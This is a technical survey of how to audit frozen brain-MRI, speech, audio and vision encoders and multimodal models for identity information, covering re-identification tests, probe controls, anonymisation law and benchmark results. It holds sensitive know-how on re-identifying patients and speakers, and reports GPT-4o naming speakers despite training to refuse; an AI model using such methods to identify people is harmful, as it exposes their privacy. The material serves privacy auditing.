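Bajar and colleagues audited five frozen encoders on two public datasets that none of the encoders had been trained on. OASIS-2 has 150 people with 2 to 5 scans each, taken over several years. MIRIAD has 69 people with 4 to 12 scans each, taken over at most two years. Both include people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy volunteers. Each scan served once as the query, with all the other scans as the gallery. Because MIRIAD offers more chances of a correct match per person, Bajar and colleagues repeated the MIRIAD test with 2 to 5 randomly chosen scans per person.

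| Encoder | Training | OASIS-2 rank-1 (D) | MIRIAD rank-1 (D) | MIRIAD rank-1, 2–5 scans each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | Weakly supervised | 92.05% (0.93) | 99.71% (0.97) | 98.83% |
| DINO-ViT | Self-supervised | 82.35% (0.78) | 98.70% (0.88) | 96.75% |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | Self-supervised | 66.47% (0.66) | 97.87% (0.79) | 91.60% |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | Self-supervised | 57.64% (0.56) | 98.16% (0.85) | 93.43% |
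| SAM-Med3D | Supervised | 13.94% (0.26) | 89.58% (0.51) | 62.46% |
| 15 anatomical measurements | None | 75.00% (0.81) | 99.93% (0.98) | not tested |
| Guessing | None | 0.68% | 1.45% | not reported |

AnatCL produced the most striking results, 99% and 92%, but its training used each person's age and three anatomical descriptors, so these results are poor evidence for what self-supervised training does by itself. SAM-Med3D is not self-supervised either, since it learned to outline organs from labelled examples. The other three encoders matched 58% to 82% of the OASIS-2 scans, which is far above chance, but only DINO-ViT did better than the 15 anatomical measurements on that dataset.

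SAM-Med3D's results also show that rank-1 accuracy can fall while linkability barely changes. With fewer scans per person, its rank-1 accuracy on MIRIAD fell by 27 points, but its linkability, D, stayed near 0.52. The scores separated genuine pairs from impostors about as well as before, but each query had fewer genuine matches that could outscore every impostor.

SAM-Med3D's low accuracy could reflect its inputs as well as its supervised training. AnatCL works on maps of grey matter aligned in detail to a common template, 3D-Neuro-SimCLR gets scans with the skull removed and a simpler alignment, and SAM-Med3D gets scans with no brain-specific preparation. On OASIS-2, accuracy falls in the same order. Bajar and colleagues warn against attributing the differences to the training objective, because architecture and training data vary too.

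OASIS-2 is distributed with skulls removed and brains aligned, while MIRIAD consists of raw head scans. SAM-Med3D could therefore use faces, skulls and head position on MIRIAD but not on OASIS-2, and its accuracy falls from 62% on MIRIAD to 14% on OASIS-2, even with similar numbers of scans per person. This drop would be expected if many of its MIRIAD matches relied on something outside the brain, though Bajar and colleagues did not test that explanation. It can't fully explain the results for the other encoders. The 3D-Neuro-SimCLR pipeline removes the skull from all scans, yet its accuracy still drops from 92% to 66%. OASIS-2 is probably also harder because it includes more people and has longer gaps between scans, during which brains age and shrink.

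Preprocessing can remove a real risk or a flaw in the test, depending on what it takes out of the scan. The skull is a real risk because it is a lasting feature of the patient, and an attacker with raw scans can use it to identify them. If a model matches scans by the angle of the head in one session, that is a flaw in the test, since the angle will not help anyone recognise the patient a year later.

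The audit skips parts of the procedure, since it includes no untrained network and compares only one embedding per scan, without testing other layers. It gives a margin of variation only for the reduced MIRIAD test, and that margin accounts for which scans were drawn but not for which patients took part. Counting each of the 150 OASIS-2 patients as one observation gives a rough 95% margin of ±6 points for DINO-ViT and ±8 points for Brain-MRI-SSL. The encoders' large lead over guessing is reliable, but the ranking of Brain-MRI-SSL and 3D-Neuro-SimCLR is uncertain, especially since it reverses with cosine similarity.

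### Near-copies, scanners and other shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that helps match samples in a test but does not belong to the person. If volunteers record at home, each on a different microphone, a model that recognises only microphones can get a perfect score for recognising speakers. Backgrounds can raise face recognition scores in the same way. Shortcuts are the most serious threat to audits of identity information because they raise accuracy and cannot be detected from the score.

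Bajar and colleagues recount that Nebbia and colleagues (2025) used frozen medical encoders to retrieve images of the same patient from collections of eye scans, photographs of the retina and chest X-rays. Engelmann and colleagues (2026) replied that the result was due to near-identical images, not the encoders. If a clinic takes two pictures of an eye in quick succession, almost any measure of similarity will pair them.

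Both sides could be right, because the result bears on two claims that need different evidence. The first is that releasing an embedding exposes the patient, which is true if the attacker holds a near-copy of the image, whatever the reason for the match. The second is that the encoder captures something lasting about patients. Showing this requires removing the near-copies and testing whether the encoder still matches patients better than a simple pixel comparison does. Bajar and colleagues also criticise Nebbia and colleagues for not defining an attacker, and without that definition it is unclear whether the test should include near-copies.

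Bajar and colleagues present their own test as free of this problem, describing MIRIAD's repeat scans as two weeks to two years apart, but some were taken at the same visit. According to *MIRIAD* (Malone, Cash and colleagues, 2013), participants had two scans in immediate succession at the start and again after 6 and 38 weeks. The paper's attendance figures imply 185 such pairs, and *Fast segmentation with the NextBrain histological atlas* gives the same number. So for 370 of the 708 scans, or 52%, the gallery included another scan of the same person from the same visit.

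Same-visit companions cannot explain most of the matching on MIRIAD. Suppose all 370 scans with a companion were matched to the right person, so that every error fell among the other 338, which could match only across visits. DINO-ViT made about 9 errors, so its accuracy on those 338 scans would be 97%. Accuracy would be about 96% for both 3D-Neuro-SimCLR and Brain-MRI-SSL, and 78% for SAM-Med3D. These figures are minimums, because they assume the worst case. A cleaner audit would still have excluded same-visit companions.

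The scanner is harder to deal with. One radiographer made all the MIRIAD scans on one machine, and according to *Replicability, Repeatability, and Long-term Reproducibility of Cerebellar Morphometry*, all the OASIS-2 scans came from a single scanner with identical settings. A model therefore cannot tell patients in the same dataset apart by their scanner. But the attacker Bajar and colleagues describe holds scans from a different clinic, and neither dataset can be used to test whether matching would still work across different scanners.

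Their test of sex prediction gives some reason for doubt. A classifier trained on OASIS-2 with Brain-MRI-SSL embeddings had a balanced accuracy of 91% when tested on OASIS-2, but 50%, no better than guessing, when tested on MIRIAD. The datasets differed in preparation and patients as well as scanners, and a classifier may fail where a distance comparison would not. With embeddings from SAM-Med3D, the worst encoder for matching patients, the classifier had 81% in the same test on MIRIAD.

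The best way to separate identity from recording conditions is to collect data in which the two vary independently, with each person recorded on several devices and each device used for several people. An evaluator can then compare similarity scores for one person on two devices with scores for two people on one device. If the different-person pairs score higher, the embeddings reflect the device more than the person. Without such data, evaluators should limit their claims to the conditions tested, such as "the same scanner, up to two years apart".

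### Control tasks for probes

Another problem is that a probe learns from labelled examples, so its success could come from its own learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if an embedding preserves all of its input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. A high score is then weak evidence of how the encoder arranges the information.

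"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studies probes that use embeddings from the language model ELMo to label each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on. For comparison, it includes a control task in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the label of every word. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

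A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A non-linear probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. It was 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but had a much greater capacity to memorise. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 increased selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to regularise such probes, did not reliably help.

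Control tasks can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer was more accurate than the second, 97.2% to 96.6%, but the second was more selective, 31.4 to 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier for a probe to identify each word and so memorise its label.

The same method can be used for traits of people, with random labels assigned to people instead of words. An evaluator gives each person a random "sex", trains the probe on some of that person's recordings and tests it on others. If the probe does well, it is recognising individuals and reproducing their labels, and it may be predicting real sex in the same way. Testing on people who were not in the training data rules this out, and Bajar and colleagues did so in their sex-prediction test.

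*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that control accuracy does not measure the probe alone. Its own probing method scored 74.48% on random labels, although other tests had shown that the method learned little by itself. The random labels were easy to attach because the embeddings already contained each word's identity. This is a defect when studying grammar but useful in an identity audit. If a probe can learn random labels for people and apply them to recordings from new sessions, the embeddings distinguish those people, or at least something that stays with them from session to session.

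Control labels can also test for a known shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on a language model's internal states, where a state's position in the chain of reasoning already helped predict the outcome. One control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, so that only position still helped predict them. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels. An auditor who suspects that a probe for patients' sex relies on the scanner could shuffle the sex labels within each scanner. If one hospital's scanner is used mostly on women, a probe that recognises only the scanner will do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

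### A legal standard for passing

None of these measures has a natural pass/fail threshold, but one candidate comes from data-protection law. The EDPB's draft guidelines treat data as anonymous if the data meet three criteria, and the consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz.

No Record Isolation requires that no combination of values in the data is unique to one individual. Embeddings will almost always fail this criterion, since two scans hardly ever produce the same 768 numbers. According to *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, No Linkage requires that nobody can link a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record of the same individual in another dataset. Rank-1 accuracy and D are most directly relevant to this second criterion.

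No Inference requires that nobody can draw a conclusion that is both specific and meaningful. A specific conclusion concerns one identified or identifiable person. A meaningful one can affect that person's rights or interests and depends on their data, not just on facts about people in general. The EDPB suggests checking this dependence by producing the data again without the person's records and seeing whether the same conclusion follows.

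If a criterion is not met, further analysis can consider who will have access to the data and what other information they hold. An embedding that is unique but impossible to connect to anyone might still count as anonymous. A low average risk is not enough under the draft, because a technique counts as successful even if it works against only one person, and a dataset is anonymous as a whole only if the risk is insignificant for everyone in it. SAM-Med3D's 13.94% on OASIS-2 is therefore not a safe level.

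In an example in the draft, someone infers the salaries of a large organisation's employees, gets one right and cannot tell which. This does not violate the criterion, because the technique gives no confidence about any particular person. Rank-1 accuracy cannot distinguish this case from one in which a few correct matches score higher than any impostor. The true match rate at a very low false match rate can distinguish them, if the test includes enough people to measure it.

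## Testing speech and audio models for speaker identification

Speech encoders are easier to compare than brain-scan encoders because many developers report results on the same benchmark, SUPERB. Two of its 15 speech tasks test how well a frozen encoder tells speakers apart. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses SUPERB to compare 33 encoders.

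### The standard test

To test identification, the evaluator averages an encoder's embeddings over each clip and trains a linear classifier to predict the speaker. The training data are about 138,000 labelled clips from VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity interviews with 1,251 speakers. The evaluator then tests the classifier on 8,251 other clips. This is closed-set identification because every speaker in the test clips also appears in the training clips. Random guessing would be correct 0.08% of the time.

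The verification test uses pairs of clips from people not in the training data. The evaluator trains a small network on top of the frozen encoder to recognise other speakers, then uses that network's internal features to compare the clips in each pair. The equal error rate (EER) therefore depends partly on what the small network learned from speaker labels.

| Frozen encoder | Parameters | Hours of training audio | Identification accuracy | Verification EER |
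|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 317 million | 60,000 | 86.2% | 5.65% |
| HuBERT Large | 317 million | 60,000 | 90.3% | 5.99% |
| WavLM Base+ | 95 million | 94,000 | 89.4% | 4.07% |
| WavLM Large | 317 million | 94,000 | 95.5% | 3.77% |
| SPEAR Large (speech only) | 327 million | 84,000 | 95.6% | 3.14% |
| SPEAR XLarge | 600 million | 197,000 | 96.3% | 2.86% |

In tests by Ashihara and colleagues, plain sound features scored 0.1% on identification and 10.3% on verification. The XLarge model from *SPEAR* (2025) appears to have the best published results on the two tests for a frozen general-purpose encoder. It learned to predict masked codes computed from two older encoders, including WavLM Large. For comparison, a network that Lepage and Dehak trained on speaker labels had an equal error rate (EER) of 1.34%.

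WavLM identifies speakers more accurately when it has more training data and more parameters. The Base version, trained on 960 hours, identified the speaker in 84.5% of clips. The same architecture trained on 94,000 hours reached 89.4%, and a model with three times as many parameters, trained on the same 94,000 hours, reached 95.5%. WavLM's training also overlays unrelated audio on the speech, and *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (2026) suggests that this helps the model learn about speakers. The effect on identification seems small. In a controlled comparison in *SPEAR*, overlaying audio raised accuracy from 87.5% to 88.4%.

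Self-supervised training does not guarantee a good score on speaker verification. Several of the 33 encoders, including a version of contrastive predictive coding, did worse than plain sound features.

Some published figures for this benchmark come from encoders that were not kept frozen. *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning* (2025) reports an EER of 0.12% after adapting the encoder with speaker labels. That figure shows how well a speaker recogniser built from the encoder can perform, but it isn't evidence of what the encoder learned from self-supervised training alone.

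Even with a frozen encoder, the result depends heavily on the probe. HuBERT Base identified 67.4% of the clips when Yang and colleagues trained the classifier at the default learning rate, and 81.4% at the best rate they tried. Ashihara and colleagues got 66.6% for the same encoder, possibly because of the learning rate. When they repeated the verification test without the small network, WavLM Large's error fell from 5.1% to 2.8%, while the error of plain sound features rose from 10.3% to 13.7%. The encoder's error was about half that of the plain features with the network and about a fifth without it.

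### Why the test combines all the layers

Older tests used only an encoder's last layer. SUPERB gives the classifier a weighted sum of all L layers,

h̃ = Σₗ αₗ hₗ, with αₗ ≥ 0 and Σₗ αₗ = 1,

where hₗ is the embedding from layer l. The evaluator trains the weights αₗ together with the classifier, so they can favour whichever layers help with the task. For wav2vec 2.0 Base, this raised identification accuracy from 45.6% to 75.2%, and for HuBERT Base from 64.8% to 81.4%.

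The difference can be much larger. Data2vec Large, another self-supervised speech encoder, identified the speaker in 76.8% of clips when Yang and colleagues combined all its layers, but in only 7.4% when they tested one late layer alone.

For wav2vec 2.0 Base and HuBERT Base, the best single layer did better than a weighted sum of layers. The weights also don't reliably show which layers contain speaker information. They partly compensate for differences in scale, so a layer with very small values can get a very large weight even if it is useless. Even after Yang and colleagues corrected for scale, the rank correlation between a layer's weight and its accuracy at identifying speakers was only 0.49. Finding the most useful layers therefore requires a separate probe for each layer.

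### What each layer contains

Chiu and colleagues did this for 11 encoders from the wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, UniSpeech-SAT and WavLM families. Their probe, which had one hidden layer of 500 units, predicted the speaker's identity and five other attributes. These were sex, which they treat as a stand-in for the acoustic quality of the voice; pitch, tempo and energy, which are features of prosody; and emotion, which they class as paralinguistic. For comparison, they also tested five encoders trained to verify speakers. The accuracies below come from the 23,603 validation clips, which give a more precise estimate than the 200 test clips.

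| Attribute | Layers where the 11 encoders peak | Accuracy at the peak | Speaker-trained encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker (1,327 people) | 0 to 9 | 72–99% | 98% |
| Sex | 2 to 18, but high throughout | 98–99% | 99–100% |
| Pitch (high, normal, low) | 0 or 1 | 92–93% | 84–86% |
| Energy (high, normal, low) | 1 to 3 in eight encoders | 66–72% | 65–67% |
| Tempo (high, normal, low) | 9 to 11 of 12, or 15 to 24 of 24 | 82–88% | 67–69% |
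| Emotion (8 labels) | 5 to 18 | 91–96% | 90–94% |

(Layer 0 is the output of the part of the network that processes short stretches of sound before the main layers. HuBERT-XLarge has 48 main layers, and tempo peaked at the last.)

Pitch and speaker identity are easiest to recover from an encoder's early layers. Tempo becomes easier to recover in the middle layers, as the encoder shifts from representing sound to representing language. Speaker identification accuracy usually falls towards the final layers. Larger encoders identified speakers with 95% to 99% accuracy, compared with 72% to 84% for smaller ones, but size made almost no difference for pitch.

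The emotion scores look better than they are. Emotional recordings make up only 16% of the data and the rest are all labeled "neutral", so a classifier that always answered "neutral" would be right at least 84% of the time.

Chiu and colleagues infer that the encoders recognise a speaker by voice quality and pitch together, because information about both peaks in roughly the same layers as information about identity. This overlap is suggestive, but a layer can contain two kinds of information without one depending on the other. The speaker-trained encoders identified 98% of speakers despite lower accuracy on pitch and tempo, so identification does not seem to require much detail about either.

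In some of the Large and XLarge encoders, speaker accuracy fell in the middle layers and rose again near the end, although earlier work had led researchers to expect the last layers to suppress information about the voice and keep information about the words. Ashihara and colleagues' results make this rise more plausible. They measured the similarity between WavLM Large's layers and found that layers 13 to 22 differ sharply from those near the input and output. They link layers 13 to 22 to linguistic information and the layers on either side to speaker information.

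Speaker accuracy may rise again in the last layers because they must predict properties of the masked sound, and information about the voice helps with that. Chiu and colleagues did not test this explanation. The rise also doesn't occur in every model. Rahul and colleagues found that speaker accuracy in Gemma-4-12B stayed close to its peak from layer 3 to layer 8 and was near chance at the end.

Chiu and colleagues' accuracies are probably higher than the encoders would achieve when recognising people in new recordings. They drew the validation clips at random from the same pool as the training clips, so both sets can contain clips from the same recording session. Much of the pool also consists of audiobooks from the same source as LibriSpeech, on which several of the encoders were trained. *Evaluating Speaker Identity Coding in Self-supervised Models and Humans* (2024) reports a similar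 overlap for the encoder BYOL-I, whose training data included some of the VoxCeleb1 recordings used to test it.

### Speech encoders and speaker encoders

On Chiu and colleagues' clips, WavLM-Large did as well as the encoders trained to verify speakers, but it did worse on the VoxCeleb1 interviews. Ashihara and colleagues found that it identified the speaker in 92.9% of the interview clips, compared with 98.5% for an encoder with a twentieth as many parameters that was trained on speaker labels. The gap in verification was smaller. In the version of the test without the extra network, WavLM-Large had an equal error rate of 2.8% and the encoder trained on labels had 2.2%. DINO, which was trained without speaker labels, also had a rate of 2.8%.

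The kind of speech probably explains much of the disagreement. Most of Chiu and colleagues' data is read aloud, often in quiet conditions. Interviews vary more in rooms, microphones and speaking style, and Ashihara and colleagues' speaker encoders had been trained on other interviews. Anyone claiming that a general encoder matches a specialised one therefore needs to specify the recordings.

The two kinds of encoder also arrange information differently. In WavLM Large, the layer weights indicate that speaker information is in the first half of the network and information about speech sounds is later. In the speaker encoders, the weights for recognising speech sounds were highest in the first block, which suggests that these encoders discard phonetic detail early. Yang and colleagues showed that layer weights are weak evidence, but Chiu and colleagues also found speaker information in WavLM's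 early layers when they probed each layer separately.

### Encoders for everyday sounds

Smart speakers and wearables use audio encoders to detect events such as breaking glass or coughing. Some of these devices send a server the embeddings instead of the recording, which may seem to protect privacy. Chhaglani (2027), in *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?*, tested four of these encoders on 100 two-second clips of speech from three men and two women. In each of ten runs, a linear classifier was trained on one clip per person and tested on identifying the speakers of 25 other clips.

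| Encoder | How it learned | Speaker (chance 0.20) | Sex (chance 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | Matching sounds to captions | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| PANNs | Human labels for sounds | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| AST | Human labels for sounds | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| YAMNet | Human labels for sounds | 0.43 | 0.73 |

The figures are balanced accuracies. Only CLAP could count as self-supervised, and only in the looser sense that applies to CLIP. The other three models learned from labels such as "dog bark", so their results are evidence that supervised training for an unrelated task can also leave speaker information in embeddings.

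Five speakers are too few to show much more than that. A classifier that recognised only a speaker's sex, and guessed among the people of that sex, would have an expected balanced accuracy of (3 × ⅓ + 2 × ½) / 5 = 0.40. YAMNet's 0.43 is hardly better. CLAP's 0.72 suggests that it distinguishes people of the same sex, but the clips come from Common Voice, whose volunteers record themselves, so each speaker may have used a different microphone, which could help CLAP tell them apart. The sex classifier was also trained and tested on the same five people.

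Chhaglani also measured how strongly each encoder's embeddings correlate with those of a speaker-recognition model. CLAP again came first and YAMNet last. Chhaglani cautions that the differences between the middle-ranked encoders are small compared with the variation between runs. Two seconds of speech is very little to learn a voice from, and an attacker with more recordings of each person would probably do better.

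### Naming a famous voice

Audio language models answer questions in words about a recording. Such a model could identify people in two ways. Its training data may have included recordings of a well-known person, from which it learned to connect the voice with the name. Or it may be able to compare two recordings and determine whether the same person is speaking, which would work even for people whose voices were not in its training data.

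He, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (also titled *The Model Hears You*), tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o could name 12 public figures. They started with 150 clips of each person, from videos published after GPT-4o's training data ended, so it could not have memorised the recordings. They then removed every clip whose speaker GPT-4o could name from the transcript alone. For each remaining clip, they took the majority answer over five sets of instructions.

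| Speaker | Known as | Correct, when GPT-4o answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | politician | 100.0% | 16.1% |
| Kamala Harris | politician | 72.1% | 6.9% |
| Grant Sanderson | YouTuber | 70.1% | 7.4% |
| Barack Obama | politician | 64.4% | 2.2% |
| Vandana Shiva | activist | 52.7% | 1.5% |
| Samuel Jackson | actor | 49.2% | 2.4% |
| Andrew Ng | AI researcher | 43.7% | 3.1% |
| Billie Eilish | singer | 42.6% | 10.5% |
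| Nikki Glaser | comedian | 40.7% | 6.9% |
| Fei-Fei Li | AI researcher | 35.7% | 3.1% |
| Jimmy Donaldson | YouTuber | 31.8% | 2.3% |
| Ocean Vuong | poet | 11.5% | 6.5% |

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to identify speakers, but it rarely refused in this test. Counting its refusals as failures lowers its success rate for Trump from 100% to 84%. Refusal rates depend strongly on the test, and in *SEA-SpeechBench* (2026) GPT-4o declined 89.5% of speaker-recognition questions.

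Fame alone does not explain the ranking. Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, ranked above Obama and far above Donaldson, whose channel MrBeast has a much larger audience. The amount of clear solo speech in the training data might matter more, but He et al. had no access to that data.

The transcript filter shows that GPT-4o could not name the speaker from the words alone, but the model may still have needed the words as well as the voice. For example, a remark about neural networks may suggest that the speaker is an AI researcher, and the voice could then indicate which one. Having someone else read the same words would separate the effect of the voice from that of the words.

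The test also lacks recordings of unknown people, which any open-set test needs. If GPT-4o called many strangers with a similar accent "Donald Trump", its perfect score for Trump would be much weaker evidence that it recognizes his voice.

### Matching two clips of a stranger

Audio language models have been much worse at comparing unfamiliar voices. In *Can Audio Large Language Models Verify Speaker Identity?*, Ren, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave three open models pairs of clips. In half the pairs, both clips were of the same person. They deliberately chose difficult pairs, such as different speakers of the same sex, or recordings of one person made over ten years apart.

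Kimi-Audio scored 64% on the same-sex set when given the clips as separate inputs, where guessing gives 50%. Joining the clips into one recording with a second of silence between them, and asking how many people were speaking, raised accuracy to 70%. For clips longer than six seconds, this change raised accuracy from 55% to 74%. For clips from different devices, accuracy stayed near 53% with both methods. ECAPA-TDNN, a conventional speaker-verification model, scored 99% on the same-sex set and 95% across devices.

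Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TS-SP*, looked beyond the models' answers to the probabilities behind them. Their score for a pair of clips is

s = log P(yes) − log P(no),

where "yes" means the same speaker. Qwen2-Audio answered "yes" to every pair, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Yet its scores were usually higher for genuine pairs, and with a better threshold the EER was 33.4%. The model had some information about whether the voices matched that never affected its answers. An evaluator who recorded only the answers would have missed it.

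Kimi-Audio's EER was 62.3%, worse than chance, so it tended to give higher match scores to recordings of different speakers than to recordings of the same speaker. Reversing the scores would give an error of 37.7%. Kimi-Audio did better in Ren and colleagues' test, which suggests that the form of the question matters a great deal, although the recordings also differed.

Li and colleagues tested three models without further training, and the best, Qwen2.5-Omni, had an EER of 32.0%. This is far higher than the 3% to 6% of frozen speech encoders, and too high to find someone in a crowd. Li and colleagues also calculated the cost of errors when only one pair of recordings in a hundred comes from the same speaker. For all three models, no threshold did measurably better than rejecting every pair.

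Fine-tuning quickly lowers the error rate. Li and colleagues trained small add-on modules, with about 14 million parameters in a model of roughly 7 billion, on 200,000 labelled pairs. The EER fell to 7.0%, and to 4.4% when they first trained the audio part to recognise 5,994 speakers. On recordings of Chinese celebrities, the same two models still had error rates of 16% to 17%. Because the labels taught the models the task, these results do not show that the original model could already identify speakers. They do show that a poor result from an open model offers limited protection against someone with labelled voices and the means to train it.

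It is less clear why the original models do so badly. They may lose information about the speaker before they answer, as Gemma-4-12B seems to, or they may detect only broad differences between voices. In *SpeakerCard-1M* (2026), Kimi-Audio chose the description with the right sex for 95% of recordings, but it was right only 49% of the time when the wrong description was a close match.

Commercial models have had mixed results. *SpeakerSleuth* (2026) tested whether models notice when a speaker's voice is inconsistent across dialogue turns. GPT-4o's audio version had a balanced accuracy of 52%, barely above chance, despite GPT-4o's success with famous voices. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 65%. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) included GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash in a same-speaker test. Li and colleagues describe its results for models without further training as weak.

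Other tests examine whether an assistant uses the voice to decide whom to trust. In *VoxPrivacy* (2026), where the right response depends on who is speaking, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in 76% of English cases and three open models in about 50%. GPT-4o's audio version was also at chance in *VoxSafeBench* (2026), and withheld a secret from only 12% of English-speaking impostors. An assistant can fail these tests by not noticing that the voice has changed, or by noticing and answering anyway, so the scores are weak evidence that a model cannot tell two strangers apart. The newest models tested belong to the Gemini 3 family, and later systems may well do better.

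## Testing vision models for face identification

As with voices, a vision model may be able to match two photos of a person who was not in its training data, or to name a person whose captioned photos it was trained on. Matching tests should therefore use people who were not in the training data, while naming tests need some who were and some who were not.

### Matching two photos

Sony and colleagues tested 41 models on face matching, most trained on images and text together. They ran each photo through the model's image encoder, without further training, and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity. The easiest test set, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), has 3,000 pairs of photos of the same person and 3,000 pairs of different people. Harder sets pair a frontal view with a profile, or photos taken years apart. The table gives the true match rate (TMR) at a false match rate (FMR) of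 1%, where random scores would yield a TMR of about 1%.

| Encoder | Training | LFW | Frontal and profile | 10 years apart | 20 years apart | 30 years apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP-H | Captions | 96.77% | 64.71% | 47.70% | 32.47% | 20.83% |
| CLIP-L | Captions | 91.73% | 87.63% | 49.73% | 34.23% | 21.00% |
| CLIP-L, larger input | Captions | 91.73% | 86.20% | 54.03% | 34.87% | 21.03% |
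| ALIGN | Captions | 50.67% | 27.97% | 15.53% | 8.53% | 3.83% |
| DINOv2-Large | Self-supervised, images only | 31.30% | 11.20% | 6.27% | 3.37% | 1.40% |
| DINO | Self-supervised, images only | 15.37% | 9.83% | 4.27% | 3.87% | 3.03% |
| ViT-L | Labelled object categories | 30.37% | 19.80% | 6.80% | 2.97% | 2.37% |

(The paper's text attributes the 34.87% to a 30-year gap, but its table places it under 20 years.)

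Of the models tested, only DINO and DINOv2 are purely self-supervised. On LFW they did about as well as encoders trained to classify objects, and far worse than CLIP. Names in captions could explain part of CLIP's lead but not all of it, because ALIGN also learned from over a billion captioned images and matched only half of the pairs that showed the same person. The models also differ in architecture and in how many photos of people they learned from.

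Self-supervised encoders can match people from some images other than face photos. DINO-ViT matched 82% of the brain scans in Bajar and colleagues' audit, perhaps because aligned scans from one machine differ mainly in anatomy, while photos of the same face differ in lighting, angle and background. Matching also does not always depend on names. Sony and colleagues report a true match rate of 97.55% for iris images, which web captions rarely link to names. However, the test was easier because a single sensor took all the images under controlled conditions.

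DINOv3, a newer self-supervised encoder, represents the parts of a face more precisely than CLIP does. In *Emergent Region-Level Facial Correspondence in Frozen Vision Foundation Models*, Al-Zyoud and El Saddik (2026) divided photos of two different people into small patches and matched each patch in the first photo to the most similar patch in the second. With DINOv3, 83.0% of matches fell in the same part of the face, such as nose to nose, compared with 67.8% for CLIP and 23.0% for random matching. Most patches show skin or hair; for eyes, brows, nose and mouth alone, the averages were 68.6% for DINOv3 and 43.3% for CLIP.

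An encoder scores higher on this test when it represents a facial part, such as the nose, similarly across people, so a high score is not evidence that it can tell people apart. The result does suggest examining middle layers, since one in DINOv3 separated the parts of the face much more clearly than the last layer did. Sony and colleagues used one embedding per photo, so their low scores for DINO and DINOv2 may underestimate the identity information elsewhere in those networks.

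### Why the easiest benchmark flatters these models

The 96.77% score on LFW is based on a threshold that accepts 30 of the 3,000 impostor pairs as matches. This 1% false match rate is far too high for searching a large gallery, and LFW has too few pairs to measure the much lower rates that such a search requires.

The pairs in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) are easy. Most impostor pairs match different people at random, so many differ in sex, age or ethnicity, and an encoder can reject them without recognising anyone. Genuine pairs may come from the same event, with the same clothes and lighting. LFW's photos come from the web and many show public figures, so caption-trained encoders may have learned from other photos of the same people, or even from the same photos. The test may therefore overstate how well these encoders match photos of private individuals.

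Specialist systems are far more accurate. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) reports that IResNet-50, a network trained on labelled faces, classified 99.83% of LFW pairs correctly. That is about 10 errors in 6,000 pairs, compared with about 127 for OpenCLIP-H at its laxer threshold of 1%. With so few errors, IResNet-50's false match rate was at most about 0.3%, and it accepted more than 99.6% of genuine pairs.

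The gap is much larger for photos taken 30 years apart. IResNet-50 still classified 98.28% of pairs correctly, but the best general encoder rejected 79% of the genuine pairs at a false match rate of 1%. A looser threshold would reduce the total number of errors but accept more impostors.

### Asking a multimodal model to compare faces

Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, can also compare faces when asked. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel gave 27 open models pairs of photos and asked whether both showed the same person. Guessing would be right half the time. Qwen2-VL-7B was the most accurate, scoring 93.28% on LFW but only 66.03% on photos taken 30 years apart. The datasets' licence terms prevented them from testing commercial models.

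An auditor should test both a model's answers and its embeddings, because either can be much worse than the other. LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers scored exactly 50% on all six datasets, as they would if it gave every pair the same answer. Yet its image encoder, which comes from CLIP, accepted 91.73% of genuine LFW pairs in Sony and colleagues' test. In contrast, InternVL3-38B answered correctly for 90.10% of LFW pairs, but its embeddings accepted only 47.50% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of 1%.

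Models match faces more accurately when they can name the person. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed models one face and asked which of four others belonged to the same person. Some faces were celebrities the model could name, and others were people invented by an image generator. All were East Asian men, so models could not use sex or broad ethnicity to tell them apart. Qwen3-VL-2B chose correctly for 77.1% of the celebrities but only 41.1% of the invented people, compared with 25% for guessing.

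When Shahgir and colleagues compared the model's internal embeddings directly, accuracy rose to 97.2% for the celebrities and 70.8% for the invented people. The embeddings therefore contained much of the information needed to match unfamiliar faces, but the model did not use it in its answers. Accuracy was still higher for the celebrities, which suggests that names explain only part of the gap. The model may have learned to distinguish celebrities' faces during training, or the invented faces may resemble each other more.

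A little training on an unrelated task, matching random squiggles, brought out some of the latent ability. After this training, which included no faces, Qwen3-VL-2B chose correctly for 60.4% of the invented people.

### Differences in error between groups

A model's accuracy can differ greatly between groups of people, which an average doesn't show. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) asked nine open models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely two photos were to show the same person. They excluded one model that gave only two different scores. The other eight included FaceLLM-8B, which its developers had fine-tuned for faces.

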